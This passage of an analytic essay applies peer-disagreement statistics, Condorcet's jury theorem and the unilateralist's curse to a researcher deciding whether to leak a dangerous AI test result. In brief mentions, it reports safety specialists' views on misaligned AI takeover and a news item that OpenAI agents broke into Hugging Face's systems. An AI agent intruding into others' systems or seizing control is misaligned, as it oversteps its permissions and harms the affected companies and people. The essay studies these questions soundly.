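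Safety specialists are another distinct population. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports interviews with 17 of them, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, on whether and how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. All 17 were already at least somewhat persuaded that AI posed an existential risk, but none came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose staff include some of the most pessimistic people in the field. The public has different worries. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in September 2025, Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said that Americans were increasingly apprehensive and feared AI would erode human abilities, while AI experts were much more optimistic.

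The researcher should therefore choose the comparison group to fit the point in dispute. People who can read the file can best judge whether the test worked, while people who have worked as evaluators can better judge what an evaluator would do. The public bears much of the risk, so it may be entitled to a say even where it is not especially likely to be right. If the researcher chooses the group only after hearing the answers, they can nearly always find one in which most people agree with them.

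### Does silence mean disagreement?

Seven of the 17 specialists accepted, to some degree, the story in which a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. The seven are a minority of all the specialists (41%) but a majority of the nine who took a side (78%). The interviewer warned against treating the other eight as opposed, because not every topic came up in every interview.

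In a team, silence can even be a sign of agreement. Before hearing from a colleague, the researcher with a credence of 0.7 should expect agreement with a probability of 0.58, as calculated earlier. Suppose colleagues who privately favour disclosure keep quiet 90% of the time, because saying so might harm their careers, while those who oppose it keep quiet 30% of the time. Then the probability that a silent colleague agrees is:

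(0.58 × 0.9)/(0.58 × 0.9 + 0.42 × 0.3) = 0.81

These rates are invented. If both groups kept quiet equally often, the researcher could learn nothing from silence. Some people also keep quiet because they have no opinion.

Psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people privately hold the same view but each believes that the others do not. Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott tested its effects in *Misperceived Social Norms* (2020), an experiment with about 500 young married men in Saudi Arabia. Asked privately, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many of the others in their session agreed. The experimenters then told a random half of the men the true share. Of the men who were told, 32% signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23% of the rest. Three to five months later, about 16% of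 the wives in the informed group had applied for a job outside the home, compared with about 6% in the other group.

Participants were chosen at random to hear the true figure, so the experiment is good evidence that mistaken beliefs about other people's opinions can keep people from acting. It does not show that such mistakes are common among AI safety researchers. A dissenter who assumes that silent colleagues agree may be just as wrong as one who assumes they disagree. The simplest way to find out is to ask each colleague separately before the group discusses the matter.

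People may also become quieter over time. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, told the company's safety committees that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They are parties to the dispute, but if they are right, silence at OpenAI has since become weaker evidence of what its employees think.

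### What the "Pacing the Frontier" petition counted

On 28 July 2026, employees of several leading AI companies published a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signers wrote that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. They added that society might need to buy time, but that competition discouraged any company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any company to slow down at that time, as Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and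 Meta*.

Mowshowitz also quotes a tally from that evening, which took its staff numbers from LinkedIn. At Anthropic, 546 people had signed, nearly a tenth of about 5,600 staff. At OpenAI, 350 had signed, or 3.3% of about 10,500. At Google and DeepMind, which the tally listed together, 1.9% of about 10,200 staff had signed.

Korbak and colleagues later put the number of OpenAI signers at 394, about 3.8% of the same staff figure. The other 96% did not necessarily disagree. People may leave a petition unsigned because they object, have not read it, know little about the subject or fear the consequences. The staff figures for Anthropic and OpenAI also include people who do not work on AI models, and the figure for Google and DeepMind appears to cover only Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz thought the organisers had concentrated on senior people, and the signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI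 and Meta and the chief executive of Anthropic.

A GitHub user, akrolsmir (2026), copied the list as *Pacing the Frontier* on the day of publication. It then had 1,134 signatures, of which 267 (24%) were anonymous. By 2 August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison. The signatures set a minimum for support among employees, but they cannot show whether supporters outnumbered opponents.

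### Accepting the danger but rejecting the act

The signers agreed on much less than one might think. Mowshowitz quotes several who work at OpenAI. Leo Gao thought that survival depended on coordinating to slow down. Dean Ball did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but wanted a plan in case it was. Another signer was "not in favor of stopping". Jacob Coxon signed as an Anthropic employee and announced his resignation less than two months later. Dario Amodei also signed, and he still runs the company.

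The text made it easier for them to sign together. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models breaking out of their test environments, while signers could mean human extinction. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was deliberately ambiguous but thought this was the right choice, because a blunter text would have attracted fewer people. The number of signatures is therefore a more reliable measure of agreement with the wording than of agreement about the danger.

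Many people take the danger seriously but reject a particular response to it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but also a belief that no company could risk slowing down alone. Yet Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its model development after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

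The dissenter on the team of nine could separate the two issues by asking each colleague first whether the test result points to a real danger, and then whether someone should send it to the evaluator without permission. Suppose six of the eight answer yes to the first question and all eight answer no to the second. The dissenter is then in a majority of seven to two on the danger. The disagreement is about sending the result without permission, and the colleagues' reasons for opposing it matter.

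| A colleague's position | What the researcher should reconsider |
|---|---|
| The result comes from a fault in the test | Whether there is a danger at all |
| The danger is real, but the company would cut the evaluator's access | Whether sending the file would help, and whether another way of raising the alarm would avoid this |
| The danger is real and the evaluator could help, but the file is not ours to send | Whether one member of the team has the right to decide |
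| No stated opinion | Little, until the colleague explains |

The colleague who says the file is not the researcher's to send may agree with the researcher about every likely consequence. That objection gives the researcher no reason to be less confident that disclosure would do more good than harm, but it may be a good reason not to disclose. The six colleagues who accept the danger could also help find a response they would support, such as jointly asking for permission to show the evaluator the result.

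### Ruling out the people who disagree

These distinctions give a determined dissenter ways to dismiss opponents. The researcher can object that one colleague has read too few transcripts, another wants a promotion, and a third has never worked with an evaluator. Each objection may be fair, but the researcher has a motive to look for such faults only in people who disagree. The Independence principle forbids using the disputed conclusion as a reason to stop counting them as peers, but it does not prevent a selective search for other reasons.

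A researcher can guard against this by deciding whose judgment to trust, and on which points, before hearing what anyone thinks. If it is too late for that, they can apply the same standard to everyone. If owning company shares makes the eight opponents biased, it also casts doubt on an ally who owns shares, and perhaps on the researcher. Someone who has fallen out with management may be biased the other way.

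Even a justified demotion usually leaves a colleague's opinion with some weight. Suppose the researcher has good independent grounds for thinking that a colleague is right only 60% of the time. The colleague's opposition then changes the odds from 7 to 3 to:

7/3 × 0.4/0.6 = 14/9

The researcher's credence falls from 0.7 to about 0.61.

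## How much is a majority worth when its members make the same mistakes?

Disagreement from one equally reliable colleague lowers the researcher's credence from 0.7 to 0.5. But all eight colleagues think showing the test result to the outside evaluator would do more harm than good. If they reached that view independently, the researcher is almost certainly wrong. If all eight took it from the same source, their agreement may be no stronger evidence than one colleague's opinion.

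### Condorcet's jury theorem

The classic argument for trusting majorities is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies to groups that answer a yes-or-no question by majority vote. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains, Condorcet assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above 50%, and that whether one member is right has no bearing on whether another is. Under these assumptions, among groups of odd size, which avoid ties, larger groups are more likely to be right, and a large enough group is almost certain to be. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time in a group of three, 90% in a group of nine and 98% in a group of twenty-five.

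These percentages apply before anyone has voted. Once the votes are in, the margin matters too, as Jaksland (2022) explains in *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*. He quotes Thomas Kelly's example of 50 people, each right 60% of the time, who split 30 to 20. The majority is then more than 98% likely to be right, because 20 opinions on each side cancel out and each of the remaining 10 multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4.

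On the team of nine, the eight colleagues' opinions alone give odds of (7/3)⁸, or about 879 to 1, that disclosure would do harm. The researcher's own judgment counts 7 to 3 the other way, so the odds that disclosure would do good are:

7/3 × (3/7)⁸ ≈ 1/377

That leaves the researcher with a credence of 0.26%. For the researcher to be right, all eight peers would have to be wrong on the same question. If each is wrong 30% of the time and their mistakes are independent, that happens on about one question in 15,000.

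Real groups rarely satisfy the independence assumption. A secret ballot stops people from copying each other's votes, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists influences that can still affect many voters at once, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and a noisy or overheated room. When one member makes a mistake, the others have often seen the same misleading evidence, so they are more likely to make it too.

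### Could anyone have predicted the agreement?

In *Belief Dependence*, Barnett asks when an additional opinion adds nothing. Suppose you cheat on a logic exam by looking at the answers of three friends who are equally good at logic. Anna has written one answer, and Beth and Chad have written the opposite. You should go with Beth and Chad, unless you saw Chad copy from Beth, in which case there is only one independent opinion on each side.

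Barnett's test is whether you could have predicted the second opinion from the first. If you could be certain that Chad would write whatever Beth wrote, you would learn nothing more by reading his answer after hers.

People can fail this test without copying anyone. In another of his examples, people try to tell a chicken's sex. Dawn goes by its head movements, while millions of others go by its strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies either. If Dawn judges a chicken to be female and everyone else judges it to be male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely. The millions may never have met, and each may have discovered the method alone, but their opinions count as one because anyone who knew their method could have predicted that they would all agree.

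Jennifer Lackey doubts that any kind of dependence makes a peer's opinion worthless. If Chad adopts Beth's answer after checking it, or at least after making sure that she is good at logic, his agreement is some further reason to trust it. If he copies it blindly, he would have copied nonsense just as readily. That makes him irrational, so he isn't Beth's peer, and you can ignore him without any special rule about dependence.

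Barnett replies that a blind copier is right exactly as often as the person he copies. If peers are people who are equally likely to be right, Chad and Beth are peers, and only his dependence on her explains why his answer adds nothing. The chicken example shows the same problem without a copier. Everyone who judges by the strut is rational and reliable, yet a million of them provide no more evidence than one.

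His test also explains why checking matters. Suppose Beth is right five times out of six, and Chad finds and corrects half of her mistakes without changing any right answers. You could no longer be certain beforehand that they would agree. Their agreement would raise the probability that the answer is right from 83% to 91%. If Chad had instead solved the problem independently and were as reliable as Beth, their agreement would raise it to 96%.

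The same applies if one of the eight colleagues wrote a memo against disclosure and the other seven agreed after reading it. Suppose the author is right 70% of the time, and each reader has an independent 50% chance of noticing if the conclusion is wrong. The seven would probably not all miss a mistake, so the researcher's credence in disclosure should fall to 0.8%. If each reader had only a 5% chance of noticing, the credence should be 41%. The researcher therefore needs to find out how carefully the seven checked the memo, and whether they have ever rejected one like it.

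Agreement can also be predictable because people are good at their work. Two researchers who are each right 70% of the time will agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes are independent. Barnett therefore defines independence separately for the case where the claim is true and the case where it is false. For example, if disclosure would do good, and learning that one colleague opposes it makes it more likely that another does, the two tend to make the same mistakes.

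### Eight opinions or one source repeated eight times

The researcher may not know whether the colleagues share a source. Suppose there is a probability s that all eight are repeating one source, such as a memo that nobody checked, and that this source is right 70% of the time. Otherwise, all eight judged independently. Their opinions then give the following odds that disclosure would do harm:

[s × 0.7 + (1 − s) × 0.7⁸] / [s × 0.3 + (1 − s) × 0.3⁸]

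The top line is the probability that all eight would oppose disclosure if it would do harm, and the bottom line is the probability that all eight would oppose it if it would do good. This is a simple case of a general formula that Mulligan derives from Bayes' theorem, in which the weight of each opinion depends on the opinions already heard.

If s is 10%, the top line is 0.122 and the bottom line is 0.030, which gives odds of about 4 to 1. Dividing the researcher's own odds of 7/3 by this ratio gives odds of 0.58, or a credence of 36.5%.

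| Probability that all eight repeat one source | Odds from the eight opinions that disclosure would do harm | The researcher's credence that it would do good |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 879 to 1 | 0.26% |
| 1% | 21 to 1 | 10% |
| 10% | 4 to 1 | 36.5% |
| 50% | 2.5 to 1 | 48% |
| 100% | 2.3 to 1 | 50% |

Even a small chance that the eight share a source matters a lot, because unanimous opposition is evidence that they do. Before hearing from them, the researcher should expect a 1.7% chance that all eight oppose disclosure if they judge independently, and a 42% chance if they repeat one source. Once all eight oppose it, the probability that they share a source rises from 10% to 73%.

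In this model, a seven-to-one vote against disclosure would be stronger evidence against it than a unanimous vote, because either all eight colleagues share a source or none do. If one of them had supported disclosure, the researcher would know that they were not all repeating one source, and the credence would then be 1.4%. A real team may not fit the all-or-none assumption, since seven people might repeat a memo while the eighth thinks independently.

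### How many independent people is a group worth?

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed that several dependent sources can be equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. There is a simple formula for averages. Suppose n equally accurate people estimate the same quantity, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The average of their estimates is then as precise as the average of this many independent ones:

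n/(1 + (n − 1)r)

Eight people whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 are worth 8/2.4, or about 3.3, independent people. Each added person helps less, because the total can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation. At a correlation of 0.2, that limit is five. *RoPoLL* (2026) applied the limit to panels of AI judges, which are language models that grade other models' answers. On two sets of questions, even an unlimited number of judges would have been worth only about two independent ones.

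Other researchers have used the formula to measure how often AI judges make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine judges had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were worth 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth 3.5 independent ones.

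The formula can be badly wrong about a unanimous yes-or-no vote. If there is a 10% chance that all eight colleagues are repeating one source, the correlation between any two colleagues' errors is 0.1, so under the formula the group is worth 4.7 independent people. That many independent opponents would leave the researcher with a credence of about 4%, but the correct figure is 36.5%. An average correlation of 0.1 can mean that every pair of colleagues is slightly prone to making the same mistakes, or that all the colleagues occasionally make the same mistake together. A unanimous vote is much weaker evidence in the second case.

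### Why a dependent majority may still deserve trust

Dependence lowers a group's overall accuracy less than it lowers the reliability of a unanimous vote. If nine people, each right 70% of the time, had a 10% chance of all repeating one source, their majority would still be right 88% of the time, compared with 90% if they were always independent. A company that followed such a majority on many questions would do well. The researcher, however, has to judge a single unanimous vote, and a shared source tends to produce unanimity.

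Jaksland uses a formula that Ladha published in 1992 to calculate how well a majority does under the worst possible pattern of dependence among its members. If the average correlation is below 0.1 and members read the evidence correctly between 78% and 90% of the time, the majority is at least 5% more likely to read it correctly than the average member. If the correlation is above 0.15, the guaranteed advantage is at most 3% and may disappear, although the actual advantage may be much larger.

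These figures are for groups of about 100 or more. For nine independent people who are each right 70% of the time, the same formula guarantees only that the majority will be right at least 63% of the time, far below the true figure of 90%. The formula is therefore little help to a small team deciding whether to trust its majority, but it shows that some dependence among the members of a large group is no reason to dismiss the majority's view.

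Eight people who have each read the same file are also better evidence than eight who have read the same memo. Jaksland uses a model by Dietrich and List in which the evidence itself sometimes points even a perfect reader to the wrong answer. In his illustration, the evidence points to the right answer 85% of the time, and each person reads it correctly 78.5% of the time. Each is then right 70% of the time, like the nine researchers.

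Suppose these figures hold for the team and all nine members rely entirely on the file. If the vote is eight to one, the eight almost certainly read the file correctly and the researcher misread it. The researcher's credence should fall to 15%, the probability that the file is misleading. A hundred more opponents who had read only the same file would not lower the credence further. To justify a higher credence, the researcher would need evidence from outside the file or a reason to think the others had all misread it in the same way.

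### Where AI safety researchers could share mistakes

*The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025) separates three reasons why several people might report the same thing: they have the same evidence, they have similar backgrounds, or they have talked to each other. All three can produce the same correlation between reports. In experiments the paper reviews, people failed to appreciate how little extra sources add when they all rely on the same evidence, but seemed to judge the effect of shared backgrounds more accurately.

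Shared evidence can mislead any number of people. For example, everyone who relied on Anthropic's first search for cybersecurity incidents would have missed the fourth incident.

Reliance on the same AI models could have a similar effect. In the later search, Claude reviewed the transcripts, so staff who relied on the results would have missed whatever Claude missed. A second model might miss it too. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 combinations of models and prompts as judges and found an error correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* also found that changing the model family, the prompt's wording style or the random starting point of training did not eliminate shared errors. But the panel in *SynthAVE* still did better than any single judge, so using several models is worthwhile. Both papers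 measured the models' own mistakes. How many of those mistakes researchers adopt is unknown, and probably depends on how often they read the transcripts themselves.

It is also a reasonable conjecture that sharing an employer leads people to make the same mistakes. Colleagues read the same internal documents and hear the same account of how an evaluator behaved last time. Many may also own shares in the company, which can make up most of a family's wealth, as Daniel Kokotajlo's did. Outside companies, researchers who depend on the same few funders might avoid conclusions they expect those funders to dislike.

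A financial interest makes opposition easier to predict, and so less informative. Suppose a colleague who owns shares opposes disclosure 90% of the time when it would do harm, but also 60% of the time when it would do good. Their opposition multiplies the odds of harm by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, instead of 7/3. Their support would multiply the odds of good by 0.4/0.1, or 4, because it goes against their interest. Even so, if eight such colleagues who were otherwise independent all opposed disclosure, the researcher's credence that it would do good would fall to 8%. A known bias in each person can therefore weaken a majority's evidence less than a small chance that everyone is repeating the same source.

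In another of Barnett's examples, a teacher explains some topics clearly and others confusingly, so the students tend to get the same problems wrong without copying each other. Safety researchers may likewise have the same blind spots if most of them learned about evaluations from the same courses and papers.

The eight also read each other's opinions in online forums and at work. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) reports earlier findings that people who could see others' predictions made more similar predictions, and that the group could become less accurate. Those findings don't show how strongly the effect applies to specialists who explain their reasons at length. Discussion can also improve each person's judgment by giving them evidence they lacked, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. After a good discussion, the eight may be less independent but individually more reliable.

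A majority can also mislead because people who disagreed with it have left, even if its members share no mistake. Suppose sixteen people judged the test result, eight on each side, and everyone who favoured disclosure except the researcher then resigned. The researcher would now be outnumbered eight to one, but the sixteen opinions together would leave a credence of 50%. Departures may have distorted opinion within AI companies in this way, but that is conjecture, and people leave for many reasons. A researcher who knows that former colleagues judged the same result should count their opinions too.

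### The dissenter's own circle

The researcher's view may also come from a close circle. Suppose five friends elsewhere, each with the same 70% reliability, know the dilemma but not its confidential details, and agree that disclosure would do good. They and the researcher belong to the same discussion group and have read the same essays about companies that ignored warnings. A colleague who knew this might have predicted all six opinions.

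If the researcher allows a 50% chance that the eight opponents share a source but treats the six supporters as independent, the researcher's credence is 98%. Allowing the same chance that the supporters share a source lowers it to 52%. The researcher has no new evidence about the test, so nearly all of the apparent certainty came from doubting only the opponents' independence.

Another opinion is worth most when it comes from someone who would make different mistakes. Mulligan imagines three equally successful racing bettors who are each 80% confident in the same horse. The first two judge horses by how they look on the morning of the race, and the third uses historical data. The first learns nothing from the second, because they use the same method, but hearing from the third should raise the first bettor's confidence to 92% on Mulligan's figures. When two people with complementary strengths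 agree, they may be more convincing than two people whose mistakes are independent, because they rarely both get the same question wrong.

For the team, an independent opinion could come from someone who reruns the test without having read the memo, or who knows from experience how the evaluator handles confidential material. If an equally reliable and fully independent person also opposed disclosure, the researcher's credence would fall from 36.5% to about 20%. The opposition would then be harder to explain as one source repeated many times.

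Showing that the majority's opinions are dependent cannot make the researcher's view more likely than it was before anyone else spoke. If it is certain that all eight peers repeat one source, and that source is as reliable as the researcher, the researcher's credence is 50%. If the source turns out to be no better than chance, the credence returns to its initial 70%. Only new evidence that disclosure would do good, or evidence that the source is wrong more often than right, would raise it further.

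## Why do well-meaning people who act alone act too often?

People considering acting alone do not always ask their colleagues first, because asking can be slow or risky. Suppose each of the nine researchers judges the test result privately and sends it to the evaluator if that seems likely to do good. All nine want the same outcome, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If disclosure would do harm, the result stays inside the company only if all nine judge correctly. The probability of that is 0.7⁹, or about 4%, so at least one researcher sends it in the other 96% of such cases.

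When each member of a group can take an action alone, and does so whenever it seems good to them, the group acts too often. Bostrom and colleagues call this tendency the unilateralist's curse.

### How the danger grows with the size of the group

In their model, an act has a true value, which is positive if the act would do good overall and negative if it would do harm. Nobody knows this value, so each person estimates it with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so people overestimate the value as often as they underestimate it.

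Suppose the true value is −1. A person acts wrongly if their error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one of N people does so is:

1 − 0.84^N

This comes to about 50% for four people, 58% for five and 79% for nine. It keeps rising towards 100% as the group grows, unless there is a limit to how badly anyone can misjudge the act.

Adding people also makes good acts more likely. If the true value is +1, no one in a group of five would act in only about one in 10,000 cases. But good acts were already likely with two or three people, so the main effect of adding more is to make harmful acts more likely. Mildly harmful acts are the hardest to prevent. With five people, an act worth −0.2 goes ahead 93% of the time, while one worth −3 goes ahead less than 1% of the time.

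Suppose the team of nine faces the same 1,000 situations. Somebody almost always sends the file in the 500 where disclosure would do good, but somebody also sends it in 480 of the 500 where it would do harm. The team therefore gets the right outcome in only 520 of the 1,000 situations, while any one member deciding for everyone would get it in 700.

Nobody in the model is selfish or biased in favour of acting. A general tendency to be too pessimistic would offset the curse in a small group, but in a large enough one somebody would still overestimate the act's value by enough to go ahead. The problem is milder if people can reverse the act, though they may still waste effort undoing each other's work or notice the harm only after it has happened.

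One of the paper's historical examples is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have imported them. In 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, had a dozen or two sent from England, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom and colleagues do not show that other landowners had considered the idea and rejected it, so the example is better evidence that one person's optimism can affect a continent than that the mistake was likely because so many people could have made it.

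### The winner's curse

Economists had already studied a similar problem in auctions, called the winner's curse. Suppose nine companies bid for an oil field that is worth $100 million to any of them. Their estimates are right on average, with a standard deviation of $10 million. The highest of the nine estimates will average about $115 million, so if every company bids what it thinks the field is worth, the winner will usually pay too much. A sensible bidder offers less than its own estimate, because winning would mean that the other eight all thought the field was worth less.

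Unlike a bidder, who wants a bargain, the unilateralist wants to serve the common good, but in both cases the most optimistic person determines the outcome. A larger group makes the majority in Condorcet's theorem more reliable, but it also pushes the highest estimate further above the true value.

The person who acts may also be less reliable than the rest. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about organisations that campaign against the mistreatment of AI systems, gives several reasons. People tend to favour their own ideas, those who make more mistakes are more likely to act when they shouldn't, and those who tolerate more risk act sooner. Suppose eight members of the team wrongly favour a harmful disclosure 30% of the time, and a ninth, who is more careless, does so 50% of the time. If exactly one person favours a harmful disclosure, there is a 23% chance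 that it is the careless member, about double the 11% chance if all nine were equally likely to make that mistake.

Better individual judgment helps a great deal. In the essay's main example, ten organisations each judge a campaign correctly 90% of the time, so the chance that none of them launches a harmful one is 35%. If having others look for flaws in their plans cut each organisation's error rate from 10% to 3%, that chance would rise to 74%.

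### When anyone can block an act

The curse also works in reverse when any one member of a group can block an action. In Norse mythology, the goddess Hel agrees to release the dead god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. One giantess refuses, and Baldr stays in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes reflect national interests, but others may reflect an honest misjudgment of what would be good for everyone.

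If the nine researchers sent the file only when all agreed, they would almost never make a harmful disclosure. But they would make only 4% of the good ones, because one mistaken objection would block a disclosure. Requiring everyone's consent would therefore lead to too few disclosures instead of too many.

Requiring just one ally has the opposite weakness, because it adds little protection against being wrong. If disclosure would do harm, at least two of the nine team members would wrongly favour it 80% of the time, compared with 96% for at least one.

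### How much more cautious should each person be?

One remedy is for everyone to act only if their estimate is well above 0. Bostrom and colleagues calculated the best threshold for a case where the true values of possible acts also follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If only one person can act, they should do so whenever their estimate is above 0. With two people, each should require an estimate of at least 0.54, and with four, at least 1.

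The threshold for two people, 0.54, comes from two corrections. Someone whose estimate is 0.54 should first expect the true value to be only 0.27, because half of the variation in estimates here comes from error. They should then assume that the other person's estimate is below 0.54, since otherwise the other person would act anyway. That lowers the expected value by another 0.27, to zero. If their estimate were below 0.54, acting would do harm on average.

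For four people, raising the threshold from 0 to 1 reduces the chance that someone carries out an act worth −1 from 50% to 9%. It also raises the chance that all four pass up an act worth +1 from almost zero to 6%. These thresholds apply when everyone knows how many people could act and follows the same rule. A researcher who doesn't know who else has the file can't calculate an exact threshold, but can still be sure that it should be higher than if nobody else had the file.

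### What if nobody else would act?

Some game theorists would object that rational people wouldn't fall for the curse. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes this argument by adapting the jury model in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). If a jury must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote changes the outcome only when all the others vote to convict. A juror who takes this into account may vote to convict despite personal doubts, so requiring unanimity can make juries more likely to convict innocent people.

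The same reasoning applies to a researcher who hasn't heard what the others think. If one of them is going to send the file anyway, sending another copy changes nothing, so the researcher's choice matters only when nobody else would send it. The researcher should therefore ask how likely disclosure is to do good if everyone else would decide against it.

Suppose each of n people judges correctly with probability p, and the others would all send the file if they favoured it. In the decisive case, all n − 1 of them must have judged against it. The starting odds are even, and one opposing judgment cancels the researcher's own. That leaves n − 2, each of which multiplies the odds by (1 − p)/p:

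credence = 1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))^(n − 2))

This is below 50% for any group of three or more. For the nine researchers it is:

1/(1 + (0.7/0.3)⁷) ≈ 0.26%

So the researcher shouldn't send the file. But the other eight can reason the same way, and if none of them would send it whatever they thought, their inaction is no evidence about their judgments. The researcher's credence then goes back to 0.7, which is a reason to send it. The others can take this step too, so the argument repeats.

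The way out is for each person who favours the act to carry it out only some of the time. Call this probability x. A colleague then refrains with probability 1 − px if the act would do good, and with probability 1 − (1 − p)x if it would do harm. If a good act would gain as much as a harmful one would lose, the rule is stable when a person who favours the act has even odds in the decisive case:

p/(1 − p) × [(1 − px)/(1 − (1 − p)x)]^(n − 1) = 1

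In the essay's example, 15 people who each judge correctly 75% of the time should each act on a favourable judgment about 15% of the time. Each of the nine researchers should do so about 23% of the time. The table compares this rule with several others.

| How the nine decide | Harmful disclosures that happen | Good disclosures that don't happen | Right outcome overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who favours disclosure sends the file | 96% | Almost none | 52% |
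| Anyone who favours disclosure sends it 23% of the time | 48% | 20% | 66% |
| All nine must agree | Almost none | 96% | 52% |
| One member decides for everyone | 30% | 30% | 70% |
| The majority decides | 10% | 10% | 90% |

Acting at random in this way is the best that nine identical people can do if they can't communicate or assign different roles. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when such a group follows its best shared strategy, no single member can improve the result by doing something else. If one researcher always sent the file while the other eight kept to 23%, the expected outcome would stay the same. But if everyone did this, harmful disclosures would again happen 96% of the time.

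The game-theoretic reply therefore weakens the curse without removing it. The nine still make nearly half of the harmful disclosures and do worse than if they had let any one member decide. They could do much better by talking to each other.

People also probably don't reason this way without help. In *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction* (Esponda and Vespa, 2012), participants guessed the colour of a ball drawn from a jar. Each participant voted alongside two computers and won $2 if the majority chose the right colour. If the ball was red, both computers voted red, and if it was blue, each voted blue only some of the time. The participant's vote could matter only if the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue. Voting blue was therefore always the best strategy, even when most balls in the jar were red.

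Without feedback, 79% of participants failed to vote this way after several rounds, and 50% failed even with detailed feedback. Another group saw the computers' votes before voting, and only 22% of them failed to draw the right conclusion. When those who had succeeded then faced the original version, where they had to imagine the computers' votes, 79% of them got it wrong. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* cites earlier experiments in which jurors seemed to vote strategically, but Esponda and Vespa point out that a juror may vote against their own evidence for other reasons, such as not wanting to be the one who decides. A researcher who can safely ask colleagues for their opinions should do that rather than try to work out what their silence would mean.

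### Counting the same colleagues twice

A researcher who actually hears eight independent colleagues oppose disclosure should also have a credence of 0.26%. The figure is the same because the evidence is the same, whether the researcher knows that the eight judged against disclosure or only supposes it.

It would therefore be a mistake to lower one's confidence twice, once because colleagues disagree and again because of the unilateralist's curse. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 10% chance that the eight colleagues are all repeating one source, and so has a credence of 36.5% after hearing from them. Discounting for the same eight opinions again would lower it to 12% without any new evidence.

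A further discount makes sense only for people whose opinions the researcher hasn't yet counted. If three independent colleagues have objected and the other five haven't spoken, the researcher's credence should be about 16%. The researcher's choice changes the outcome only if those five also choose not to send the file. If they would have sent it had they favoured disclosure, the credence in that case falls to 0.26%. The inaction of other people in the company who have the file also counts, especially if they would probably have acted had they thought disclosure would do good.

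### When everyone makes the same mistake

The model's figures depend on people's errors being independent. If everyone makes exactly the same error, they all act or none of them do, so a group of any size is no more dangerous than one person, and the chance that someone goes ahead with an act worth −1 stays at 16%. The table also includes an intermediate case, where the correlation between any two people's errors is 0.5.

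| People able to act | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 4 | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 58% | 41% | 16% |
| 9 | 79% | 52% | 16% |

Much of the effect remains even when people's errors are strongly correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the harmful act is still more than three times as likely when nine people can each carry it out as when only one can.

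The eight-to-one split shows that the team's members don't all make identical errors. If the other eight are repeating one source, the team has two independent judgments instead of nine. When disclosure would do harm, there is a 51% chance that at least one of the two wrongly favours it. The curse is therefore weaker if the majority's judgments aren't independent, but the researcher still has to allow for being the more optimistic of two equally reliable judges.

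### The principle of conformity and the Pentagon Papers

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity for people who want to serve the common good and can each carry out or block an act alone. These people should become less ready to do so, until the group can no longer be expected to act too often or too rarely. They can share their evidence, adjust their beliefs on the assumption that their own choice will be decisive, or leave the decision to the group, for example by accepting a vote. Someone who leaves the decision to the group doesn't have to change their mind, which the paper sums up as "comply in action, defy in thought". Even a researcher with a steadfast view of disagreement could therefore follow the principle.

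The leak of the Pentagon Papers seems to count against deciding by an imagined vote among one's peers. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg gave the press a secret government history of the Vietnam War that he had worked on. It revealed how hopeless the American military position was. Bostrom and colleagues assume that most people with the security clearance to read it didn't think a leak would serve the common good. If Ellsberg had followed an imagined vote among those people, he would have kept the history secret, which many would now consider the wrong decision.

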